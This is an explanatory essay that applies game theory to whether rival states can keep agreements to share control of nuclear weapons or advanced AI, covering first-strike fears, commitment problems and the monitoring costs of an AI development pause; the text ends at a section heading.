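# Whether Agreements to Share Control Between Rivals Hold When One Side Can Defect First

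## What sharing control means, and the payoffs that decide whether it lasts

Under joint control of a technology, neither of two rivals may use or advance it except on terms that both accept. Rivals consider joint control when the first to master a technology could gain a lasting advantage and a race to master it would be costly or dangerous for both. The question arose with nuclear weapons in the 1940s and has arisen again with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Armed factions face a version of it when they end a civil war by dividing the government and the army between them. In each case an agreement spares both sides the race, but a side that breaks it while the other still complies may gain a permanent advantage. The first breach by either side, open or secret, is called the first defection. Much of the research on such agreements is about whether the prospect of that breach alone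 is enough to undo them.

### Three forms of joint control

Rivals can hand the technology to a common body that owns it or runs it for both. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an AI counterpart in which one international project does all the frontier development and checks on computer chips confirm that nobody runs a competing project. They regard this as a large political demand at present.

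The voting rule in such a body can determine whether each rival keeps a share of control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out two options for a joint project among the United States and its allies, and both would also apply between rivals. One follows the UN Security Council, whose permanent members can each block a decision. The other is simple majority voting with one vote per state, as in the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under majority rule, a coalition can outvote one of the rivals, which then no longer shares control in any useful sense.

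Rivals can instead keep separate programmes and give each other a veto. Aarne and Petrie discuss a proposed device on AI chips that would control what the chips may run. In the bluntest version, each bloc of states could disable much of the other's computing power by withholding an operating licence. A narrower veto would cover only the training of new and more powerful models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of chips that require several states' approval before a large training run. Aarne and Petrie expect the veto to give a lagging state leverage to press the leader to slow down or share, though they do not expect states to use it regularly.

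The remaining form is mutual restraint under inspection, the usual method of arms control. Each side keeps its own programme, accepts a limit, and lets the other verify compliance. The economist Gan (2026) uses Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, as his example in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would happen only in audited clusters.

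Proposals for AI institutions often combine older models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists precedents that include CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run jointly, and various arms control agreements. The choice of form still determines what a defector has to do. A member of a common project might start a secret second project or seize the facilities on its own soil. A state under a mutual veto has to defeat the lock on the chips or make chips without one, and Aarne and Petrie expect the second route to be gradual enough for others to react. A state under inspection alone can hide the forbidden work or stop admitting inspectors.

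### Agreements without an enforcer

A court can make a firm that breaks a contract pay, but states have no such court above them. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) attributes much of the difficulty of cooperation to this absence. Without such an authority, a policy that rewards both sides if both follow it may bring disaster to a side that follows it alone. Even when leaders sign in good faith, they cannot bind their successors, who may want different things. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) argues that states cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises, because they cannot hand final control over their conduct to a higher power.

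A common body does not fill this gap, because it has only the powers and guards that its members leave it. Treaty law does not fill it either. The United Nations does not accept North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but North Korea has built nuclear weapons anyway. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what would hold great powers to a limit on AI training if none of them could physically stop the others. He expects that material penalties would be minor and that states would comply mainly to avoid the damage a violation would do to their reputations.

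No outside authority can compel rivals to keep an agreement to share control, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it out of self-interest. Whether it lasts therefore depends on what each side stands to gain and lose.

### The four payoffs

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces those stakes to four numbers. Each side can either keep the agreement or break it, which gives four possible results for a side:

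- The cooperation payoff, C = 2.5, is what a side gets when both keep the agreement.
- The breakout payoff, T = 3.2, is what a side gets when it defects and the other does not answer in time.
- The race payoff, R = 1.0, is what a side gets when both have abandoned the agreement.
- The exposed payoff, S = 0.6, is what a side gets when it keeps the agreement while the other breaks out.

The numbers are Gan's. He chose them to illustrate a pause in AI development and did not estimate them. They come from a simple account of what a country might care about. Survival is worth 1 to it, whoever controls the technology. Sole control is worth a further 4, or 2 if the rivals end up with half each. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all of this value is 10 percent if both sides pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing the technology costs 0.8 and pausing costs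 0.2. Multiplying the surviving value by the chance of survival and subtracting the cost gives the four payoffs:

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Both sides have the same payoffs, so one table covers the whole situation. Side A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
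| **A keeps the agreement** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A breaks it** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 2.5 by keeping it too and 3.2 by breaking it. If B breaks the agreement, A gets 0.6 by keeping it and 1.0 by breaking it. A does better by breaking it in both cases, and the same holds for B. Both therefore break the agreement and get 1.0 each, although they would have gotten 2.5 each if both had kept it.

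This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the ordering T above C above R above S defines. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran the first experiment on it in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does. (Textbooks often use different letters: in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), R stands for the reward of mutual cooperation and P for the punishment of mutual defection.)

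Talking beforehand does not help the suspects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that, contrary to a common belief, they would fail even if the police did not keep them in separate rooms. If they could meet and promise silence, each would still do better by confessing, especially if convinced that the other would stay silent. Game theorists call such unenforceable promises "cheap talk."

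### How a change in one payoff changes the problem

A prisoner's dilemma requires that each side have two motives to defect. The first is the gain from defecting against a rival who cooperates, which is T minus C, or 0.7 in Gan's numbers. The second is protection against a rival who defects, which is R minus S, or 0.4.

If breaking out is worth only 2.0, perhaps because the defector could not keep what it won, then C becomes the best payoff, and neither side wants to break an agreement that the other will keep. Each side still has reason to fear that the other will defect, since a side that keeps the agreement alone gets 0.6 instead of 1.0. This game is called a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

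In a stag hunt, a side's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. If that chance is p, keeping the agreement yields 2.5p + 0.6(1 − p) on average, and breaking it yields 2.0p + 1.0(1 − p). Keeping it is at least as good when p is at least about 0.44. A side that considers its rival as likely to cooperate as not should therefore cooperate, but the advantage is small, an average of 1.55 against 1.50. Other stag hunts require a higher chance of cooperation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the payoffs are 4 for catching the stag together, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and 0 for waiting alone, so p must be at least 0.75. Jervis pointed out that suspicion can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, because a hunter who voices it gives the others a reason to leave.

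If T returns to 3.2 and S rises above R, say to 1.4, being left behind is still bad, but joining the race is worse. Each side now does best to break the agreement if the other keeps it (3.2 against 2.5) and to keep it if the other breaks it (1.4 against 1.0). This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Neither side needs to defect to protect itself any more, but each is still tempted to defect to get ahead, and more so if it believes its rival will back down. If both believe this, they end up in the race, which is the worst outcome for both.

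| Game | C | T | R | S | Best choice if the rival keeps the agreement | Best choice if the rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Break | Break |
| Stag hunt | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Keep | Break |
| Chicken | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Break | Keep |

Deciding which of these games two real rivals are playing is harder than doing the arithmetic. Officials sometimes rank outcomes this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded in favour of building. It did not mention the case in which neither built, which C represents.

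The rivals may also have no bargain to protect. If one side prefers the race to mutual restraint (its R exceeds its C), they are in what Oye calls deadlock. He advised analysts who observe a conflict to check for deadlock before asking why cooperation failed. So the absence of an agreement is weak evidence that fear of a first defection prevented one.

### Equilibrium, threats and the order of moves

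An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each side, from which no side gains by departing alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both sides break the agreement. The stag hunt has two, one with both keeping it and one with both breaking it. Chicken also has two, and in each of them one side breaks the agreement and the other puts up with it. (Stag hunt and chicken each have a further equilibrium in which both sides choose at random.)

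A strategy covers what a side would do in every possible situation, including those that never arise, so an equilibrium can depend on a bluff. Suppose only A can break out, B would find out in time to respond, and B threatens to restart its own programme if A does. If A believes the threat, it expects 2.5 from keeping the agreement and 1.0 from a race, so it keeps the agreement. B never has to act, so neither side gains by changing its strategy, and the two strategies are an equilibrium whether or not B would really restart its programme.

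A subgame perfect equilibrium meets a stricter standard, because every threat in it must be worth carrying out if the other side defects. B's threat meets this standard with Gan's numbers, since B would get 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. It fails in the chicken example, where B would get 1.4 by waiting and 1.0 by restarting. A would foresee that B would wait, so A would break out and collect 3.2. A threat to answer a defection is therefore believable only if R exceeds S.

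In the example, B chose after seeing what A had done, so the moves were sequential. Moves are simultaneous when each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with two firms planning advertising campaigns. One may commit months before the other, but if neither knows what the other has decided, their moves are simultaneous. Likewise, if a government starts a secret programme in March and a rival makes its own decision in September, still unaware of the programme, their moves are simultaneous.

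Many situations mix the two kinds. In Gan's model of monitoring, both countries secretly choose whether to pause or advance, but if inspectors catch one of them in time, the other can respond knowing what happened. Jervis argued that a less vulnerable state, one that can survive being cheated, has less need to choose before seeing what its rival does.

### Four views of whether joint control can last

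Some argue that the chance to defect first defeats any agreement between rivals, because each expects the other to take it. Others argue that quick detection and a prepared response can make defection unprofitable, that a shared danger can make defection less attractive even to the side that succeeds at it, or that the arrangement can be designed so that a defector gains little by leaving. The disagreement is about whether rivals act simultaneously or in turn, how often monitoring misses cheating or reports cheating that never happened, and when the first defection comes.

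## Why the chance to defect first may defeat any agreement

A side may break an agreement it would like to keep because it fears its rival is about to do so, or because it expects the terms to become unfavorable later and sees a better chance in acting now. Pessimists about joint control rely on both arguments. Most of the theory concerns war, where the first defection is an attack, but the reasoning extends to any agreement where moving first gives an advantage.

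### Fear of a surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the argument from fear with a burglary. An armed householder meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked whether such fears could multiply between rational players until a small chance of attack became a large one.

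He first listed the fears as a series of probabilities: that the rival wants to attack, that the rival thinks the other side wants to, and so on. This didn't work because each probability was a separate guess, and nothing in the problem let him derive one from another.

Schelling then built a game in which, with the payoffs labelled as before, C = 1, T = 0.5, R = 0 and S = −0.5. This is a stag hunt, since neither side wants to attack a rival that will stay peaceful. He added a chance, P, that a side attacks even though it should not, perhaps through irrationality or a mistake. Each side knows the other's P.

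If P is 0.2 for both sides, each expects 0.64 when both choose peace, and a side that attacks instead expects 0.4. Both therefore choose peace, and fear doesn't raise either side's chance of attacking above the original 20 percent. If P is 0.8 for both, peace yields 0.04 and attacking yields 0.1, so both attack. Peace fails in this game if either side's P is above 0.5. If one side's P is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2, the side at 0.2 attacks to protect itself, and its rival, foreseeing this, attacks too.

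Fear therefore either changes nothing or makes war certain. Schelling found the same when the players took turns, although the total risk of an unprovoked attack then grows with the number of turns. If that risk is 20 percent at each of the rival's turns, peace holds with three turns left (a total risk of 49 percent) and fails with four (59 percent). A long agreement could therefore fail where a short one would hold.

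Other models did produce a multiplier. In one, people shoot from nervousness, and each person's nervousness makes the other more nervous. Shooting in this model is a reflex rather than a choice, but Schelling noted that a committee could behave similarly if its members had different thresholds for voting to attack.

His model with rational players depends on imperfect warning systems. A system that misses fewer real attacks also raises more false alarms, and a false alarm can set off an attack. A side that thinks an attack more likely will usually make its system more sensitive. That side then becomes more dangerous to its rival, which adjusts its own system in response. Both would be better off with less sensitive systems, but neither can reliably observe how much evidence the other requires before it strikes. States that police a limit on AI could face the same problem if each had to decide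 how much suspicion justified restarting its own programme.

### Slight doubts about what the other side sees

Peace can also fail without false alarms or irrational attacks. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, modelled two groups that decide in each period whether to attack. If neither does, both receive the benefits of peace and the game continues. If either attacks, the game ends with fixed payoffs.

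When both groups know exactly what peace is worth, permanent peace is an equilibrium if C, the total value of staying at peace, is at least T. The payoffs R and S do not matter, because nobody expects an attack.

Now suppose that each group sees the value of peace with a small error of its own. A group that considers peace only just worthwhile has to allow for the possibility that its rival's estimate is slightly lower and that the rival will attack. It therefore stays peaceful only if peace looks somewhat better than that. Its rival reasons in the same way and raises its own standard, which gives the first group more to fear. For identical groups, peace survives this process only if

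C − T > R − S.

The left side is what a group loses by attacking a peaceful rival, and the right side is its need for protection against an attack. The condition applies however small the errors are, so better intelligence about the benefits of peace can remove the problem only if it removes all doubt.

The stag hunt with C = 2.5, T = 2.0, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6 passes this test narrowly, by 0.5 to 0.4. If only the exposed payoff, S, fell to 0.4, the game would still be a stag hunt, but it would fail the test by 0.5 to 0.6 and the agreement would fail.

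Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that moderately destructive weapons can make peace less stable, because they give each side more reason to strike before the other does. Extremely destructive weapons typically make peace more stable, because even a successful attacker suffers too much. They also found that a promise of outside intervention can support peace by making a surprise attack less damaging to its victim.

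Baliga and Sjöström (2019) reached a related result in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* for two rivals who can each challenge the division of a territory. Each rival knows its own cost of challenging but not the other's. Some rivals have costs so low that they will challenge no matter what the other does. Those with slightly higher costs may then challenge because they fear facing such a rival, which gives those with still higher costs a reason to fear them too.

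In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a larger first-mover advantage raises the probability of conflict. A side that faces a challenge concedes more to avoid fighting at a disadvantage, so challenging becomes more attractive. But fear drives the conflict only if the first-mover advantage is large and the losses from fighting are fairly small. Otherwise the game resembles chicken, and a side challenges because it expects its rival to back down. They add that fear could also matter when the losses are large if a surprise attack left no chance to concede. A secret breakout from joint control seems closer to that case than to an open territorial claim.

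People appear to fear attacks that nobody wants to make. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) ran a laboratory game in which a player could disable an opponent, who then lost all earnings and could not retaliate. The players showed no pure nastiness but strongly feared it in others. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

### Promises that a stronger rival would not keep

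A growing temptation to defect can defeat an agreement even without uncertainty. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon described a commitment problem in which two sides prefer a deal to war, but one of them will later want to break it and cannot bind itself now. A declining state may then attack while it is still strong, even if it does not expect its rival to attack later, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival has grown stronger.

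Fearon used the example of Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914. Their leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to avoid an attack by promising restraint. But Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate a breach once Russia had grown stronger, so the promise was not worth making.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this reasoning into a general condition. Two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. Either can start a fight, which destroys a fraction of all present and future benefits and gives the rest to the winner permanently. Side 2 is strong now, but side 1 will be stronger in the next period. Side 2 attacks if

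M₂(now) > 1 + δ × [B − M₁(next)].

M₂(now) is what side 2 can expect from fighting today, and M₁(next) is what side 1 can expect from fighting in the next period. B is the total value of the benefits, and δ (delta) is the weight each side gives to the next period compared with this one. The right side of the inequality is the most that side 1 can credibly promise. Side 1 can give up all of today's benefit but, from the next period on, only what remains after it keeps as much as it could win by fighting.

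Suppose δ is 0.9, so B is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, and fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits. Side 2 would win a fight today with probability 0.7, but from the next period on, side 1 would win with that probability.

- By fighting today, side 2 can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6.
- By fighting in the next period, side 1 could expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6, so it will not accept less then.
- The most that side 1 can credibly promise today is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 5.6) = 4.96.

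Side 2 attacks because fighting gives it 5.6 on average, which is more than 4.96. Side 1 gets 2.4 on average. Both sides know they would have done better with a deal that gave side 2 and side 1 6.5 and 3.5 respectively. But in the next period side 1 could get more by fighting than by honouring that deal.

Rivals that share control of a technology could be in this position if one of them expected to outgrow the terms, for example because its chip industry was advancing faster. The side that was falling behind would then have the stronger reason to defect first. The result is sensitive to the numbers, however:

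| Change to the example | Side 2's gain from fighting now | Most that side 1 can credibly promise | Side 2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 4.96 | Attack |
| The same shift in power takes four periods, in equal steps | 5.60 | 6.33 | Keep the peace |
| Fighting destroys a quarter of the benefits | 5.25 | 5.28 | Keep the peace |
| The next period counts for only half as much as this one | 1.12 | 1.44 | Keep the peace |

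The last row conflicts with the common idea that rivals cooperate more when they care about the future, because here caring about the future gives more weight to the periods in which side 1 cannot be trusted. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested this prediction in a bargaining experiment where the sides' strength changed, and the results supported it.

Powell showed that an advantage in striking first creates the same problem. A side that bargains gives its rival the chance to strike, which immediately weakens its own position. If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits and both sides are patient, no agreement is safe when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

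The agreement itself can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and war followed. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. A state might refuse to hand over chips or open its laboratories for the same reason. Fearon found that such concessions lead to war only if they cannot be made in steps small enough to avoid a sudden change in strength.

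### A prize that the winner keeps for good

Both arguments become stronger if the winner's advantage is permanent. Fearon compared this situation to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Neither can deter a betrayal by threatening to punish it later, because the victim would be dead.

If each side collects Gan's payoffs again in every period, a breakout that the rival can answer gains 0.7 once (3.2 instead of 2.5) and then loses 1.5 in every period of racing (1.0 instead of 2.5). A breakout that the rival can never answer gains 0.7 in every period. The winner then loses nothing by ending cooperation, so patience gives it no reason to hold back. A permanent lead also lowers the exposed payoff, because the side left behind never catches up, and this increases the fear that Chassang and Padro i Miquel described.

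A defection that the loser can never reverse can also remove a source of caution. Baliga and Sjöström give an example with two periods in which each side challenges the other 20 percent of the time if it ignores the future. If both sides give enough weight to the second period, neither challenges in the first, because a side that lost territory would fight harder to recover it. If the loser could never recover anything, the winner would not have to fear this.

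Several writers on AI believe that advanced systems offer a prize of this kind. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) contrasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, with overfishing. A country that overfishes shrinks its own reward by destroying the stock, whereas a lead in AGI might grow, and a rival would have no means of retaliation comparable to a second nuclear strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the second side to arrive keeps no control at all. If a side then faces the same danger of catastrophe whether it races or waits, even a slim chance of controlling the technology makes racing the better choice. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis and finds a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence.

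All of this assumes that the winner's advantage would be permanent, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reviews reasons to doubt that. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a first strike assisted by superintelligence, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Policymakers may also dismiss the prospect as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely. But even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

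### How often the conditions hold

The pessimists' case holds only if moving first brings a large advantage or power shifts quickly. Agreements can survive smaller advantages, and there are few clear examples of wars caused by a first-strike advantage alone. Fearon pointed out that European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. Striking first also had political drawbacks, and leaders worried about the military advantage only late in the crisis. He thought it more plausible that such advantages reduce the number of workable agreements and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

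He was also sceptical of spirals of fear. He saw little reason why two states in a stag hunt could not settle the matter by talking, and he cited work by Powell that found no such spiral between rational adversaries. This objection is fair in the simplest case but weaker where each side is unsure how the other values the agreement, because a state that planned to defect would offer the same reassurances.

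There is stronger historical evidence for shifts in power as a cause of war. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon thought that fear of Russian growth made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914 but probably did not cause the war by itself.

In the laboratory, the commitment problem has a real but limited effect. In the experiment reported in *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a rising player made an offer in each of two stages, and a declining player could accept it or fight. Theory predicted that players would always fight under some conditions and never under others. They fought less when the shift in power was smaller or when the rising player could make a binding promise, but the differences were far smaller than predicted. Communication and repeated play with the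 same partner also reduced fighting. When fighting was very costly, players almost never fought if the rising player's first offer was large enough.

Under joint control, the losses from fighting correspond to what both sides lose when the agreement collapses. An open breach that starts a dangerous race might cause large losses, which would make the commitment problem less severe. But a defector might lose very little by breaking out quietly, and then even a modest shift in power could provoke a breakout.

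### Schelling's reply

Schelling argued that rivals share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it. A side can therefore benefit from limiting its own ability to surprise its rival, provided the rival can see that it has done so.

Suppose, as in Schelling's model, that a successful surprise attack is worth 1.2 and peace is worth 1, so each side wants to attack a peaceful rival. If measures on both sides reduce the chance of surprise to one half, an attack is worth only 0.6 on average. Peace then holds as long as the chance of an irrational attack is below 40 percent. Schelling compared the rivals to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their common vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

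Larger arsenals can reduce the advantage of striking first. In one example, each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile. An attacker that wants to leave its victim with fewer than 100 missiles must fire just over 200 if the victim starts with 200, but more than 2,400 if the victim starts with 800. Schelling also saw a benefit in both sides having missile submarines that the other could not find, since neither would then need to fire early to avoid losing them.

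None of this depends on trust. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), first published in 1960, Schelling suggested that rivals would understand their common interest better if they openly admitted their distrust. His example was the pause in nuclear testing at the time, which both sides seemed to be observing without a formal agreement because each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too.

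A similar remedy may work when power is shifting. Fearon noted that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, if this removes its rival's reason to attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains for this purpose.

Schelling acknowledged that experts may disagree about whether a given measure favours the attacker or the defender, and that a limit narrow enough to analyse properly may favour one side too much for the other to accept. He also acknowledged that technology can reverse the effect of a measure after the rivals have agreed to it. For example, a satellite that both sides welcome because it warns of an attack may turn out a year later to be more useful for choosing targets.

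## Why quick detection and a ready answer may keep rivals honest

A defector benefits from breaking out only until its rival responds. If the response comes soon, the defector gains little and then faces the race it started. Quick detection shortens the advantage of a surprise, whereas Schelling's measures would have weakened the surprise itself. The argument depends on how quickly a breach is detected and whether the injured side is ready and willing to act.

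### The condition for cooperation in repeated play

Suppose two rivals play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with no fixed end, and each sees after every period what the other did. Both follow a rule called "grim trigger," keeping the agreement until the other side breaks it and then defecting forever. Each weights the next period's payoff by δ, which can reflect patience, the chance that the relationship continues, or both.

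A side that keeps the agreement gets C in every period. A side that breaks it gets T once and R in every later period. In a weighted average over time, the present period counts for 1 − δ and all later periods together count for δ, so keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it if

C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, or equivalently δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With Gan's payoffs, the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. Breaking the agreement benefits only a side that gives the next period less than about a third of the weight it gives this one. The threat behind the rule is believable because defecting is the best reply to a rival that will always defect. The rule therefore forms a subgame perfect equilibrium.

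A period here is the time it takes to notice a breach and respond to it. If a government gives next year 90 percent of the weight of this year and a response takes ten years, δ is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and cooperation still passes the test. If the response takes 11 years, δ is 0.31 and cooperation fails the test. For a government that gives next year only half the weight of this year, the response has to come within about 20 months. These limits apply only if even a late response brings the defector back down to the race payoff.

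### What the folk theorem leaves open

Grim trigger illustrates a more general result called the folk theorem. It states that players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*). *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) credits Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin with the version for subgame perfect equilibria, which assumes that players observe each other's moves perfectly. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) extends the theorem to imperfect observation, provided the players can control false alarms and missed cheating.

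The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because mutual defection in every period is also an equilibrium. If B always defects, A can do no better than to defect as well.

In effect, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The table lists each side's total payoff over all periods, with side A's first. It uses Gan's payoffs and a δ of 0.9, and each side picks one of two strategies.

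| | B cooperates until betrayed | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates until betrayed** | 25, 25 | 9.6, 12.2 |
| **A always defects** | 12.2, 9.6 | 10, 10 |

A side loses only 0.4 by cooperating with a rival that always defects, but it gives up 12.8 by defecting against one that would have cooperated. It should cooperate if it sees even a 3 percent chance that the other side will. The required confidence rises as the future counts for less, reaching 50 percent when δ is 0.42 and 100 percent when δ is 0.32. Rivals just above the basic threshold could cooperate in theory, but only if each were almost sure that the other would.

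Laboratory results loosely follow this pattern. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money, mostly in repeated games that ended at random. By the seventh game, 49 percent of players cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent when it could not. The rate was only 56 percent when cooperation was also the better choice against a rival equally likely to cooperate or defect. Rates were high only when cooperating made sense even for a player who seriously doubted that the other would cooperate.

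Players also needed practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated from the pooled data that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 percent increased cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. Rivals negotiating over a decisive technology are unlikely to get that much practice.

### A secret advance as a gamble

In the repeated game every breach comes to light after one period. Gan drops this assumption in his model of an agreement to pause AI development, where inspectors may find a secret programme too late or not at all. The game runs as follows:

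1. The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the rate per month at which inspectors would find a secret programme.
2. The other country accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race and get R.
3. If it accepts, each country pays 27 × m for the monitoring in advance.
4. Each country then decides, unseen by the other, whether to pause or to advance.
5. If only one advances, inspectors have a limited time to find out. This is the response window, the time between a secret defection and the point after which an answer no longer restores the race payoff.
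6. After a timely finding, the country that kept the agreement can restart its own programme, which gives both sides R, or go on waiting. Waiting leaves the defector with T and the other side with S, and so does a finding that comes too late.

When a country's rival keeps the agreement, a secret advance yields T (3.2) if it is not detected in time and R (1.0) if it is. If the chance of timely detection is 20 percent, the advance is worth an average of 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.76, more than the 2.5 from compliance. At 40 percent it is worth 2.32, so compliance is better. The cost of monitoring does not affect this choice because the country has already paid it.

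If q is the chance of a timely finding, compliance is at least as good when

C ≥ (1 − q)T + qR, or equivalently q ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The threshold is again 32 percent because the defector faces the same trade in both games, giving up C for a mixture of T and R. In repeated play it gets T now and R later, and δ is the weight it puts on later rounds. In Gan's game it gets either T or R, and q is the chance of R. Detection is still different from patience, which plays no role in Gan's game because there are no later rounds.

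### What deterrence costs and who will pay

Findings arrive at random at a constant rate, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this equal to the required 32 percent gives the least monitoring that deters:

minimum m = (1/w) × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = 0.383/w.

With a window of 12 months, the minimum detection rate is 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, which is far slower than "quick detection" suggests.

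Willingness to pay sets an upper limit. The agreement is worth C − R = 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring:

maximum m = (C − R)/27 = 0.056.

Gan proves that mutual compliance can be an equilibrium if and only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. When the countries differ, the country that is harder to deter sets the minimum, and the country with less to gain relative to its monitoring costs sets the maximum.

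His example passes the test. Each country pays 0.86 for monitoring and ends up with 1.64, against 1.0 in a race, so the inspections consume more than half of what the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost twice as much, the maximum would fall to 0.028 and there would be no agreement, even though inspectors would still be able to deter cheating. A window of six months would also rule it out, by raising the minimum to 0.064. (Gan finds that the window shrinks during a pause, as computing power grows.)

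Any delay in responding leaves inspectors less time to find a breach. If the injured country needs two months to restart its programme, inspectors have only 10 of the 12 months, and the minimum rises to 0.038. Keeping a programme ready to restart can therefore replace some inspection.

The result is more sensitive to the value of a breakout. The table keeps Gan's other numbers and changes only T.

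| Breakout payoff (T) | Chance of timely detection needed | Minimum findings per month | Will both sides pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 32% | 0.032 | Yes |
| 3.6 | 42% | 0.046 | Yes |
| 4.0 | 50% | 0.058 | No |
| 7.0 | 75% | 0.116 | No |

Once a breakout is worth more than about 3.9, the monitoring needed to deter it costs more than the agreement is worth. People who expect advanced AI to give its first owner a lasting advantage think a breakout would be worth much more than that.

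### Deterred, but not prevented

With the minimum level of monitoring, a country that broke out would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Governments in the model are deterred because breaking out is no better for them on average than complying, and they care only about the average. A government that overestimated its chances, or wanted sole control more than its rival thought, might break out anyway and would probably succeed.

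Making a breakout unlikely to succeed is much more expensive. To hold its chance of success to 10 percent, the two countries would need 0.19 findings per month, which would cost each about 5.2, more than three times the agreement's entire benefit. With the most monitoring that both would pay for, a breakout still has a 51 percent chance of success.

As in the folk theorem, conditions that favor cooperation do not guarantee it. A country that accepts the agreement but expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. Pausing yields R if inspectors catch the rival in time and S if they do not, while advancing yields R for certain.

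Some of Gan's simplifications favour the agreement. His inspectors never report cheating that did not happen, both sides see every finding, and monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. But he also leaves out repeated renewals of the agreement, which could support cooperation by giving each side more to lose later.

### Whether the injured side would really answer

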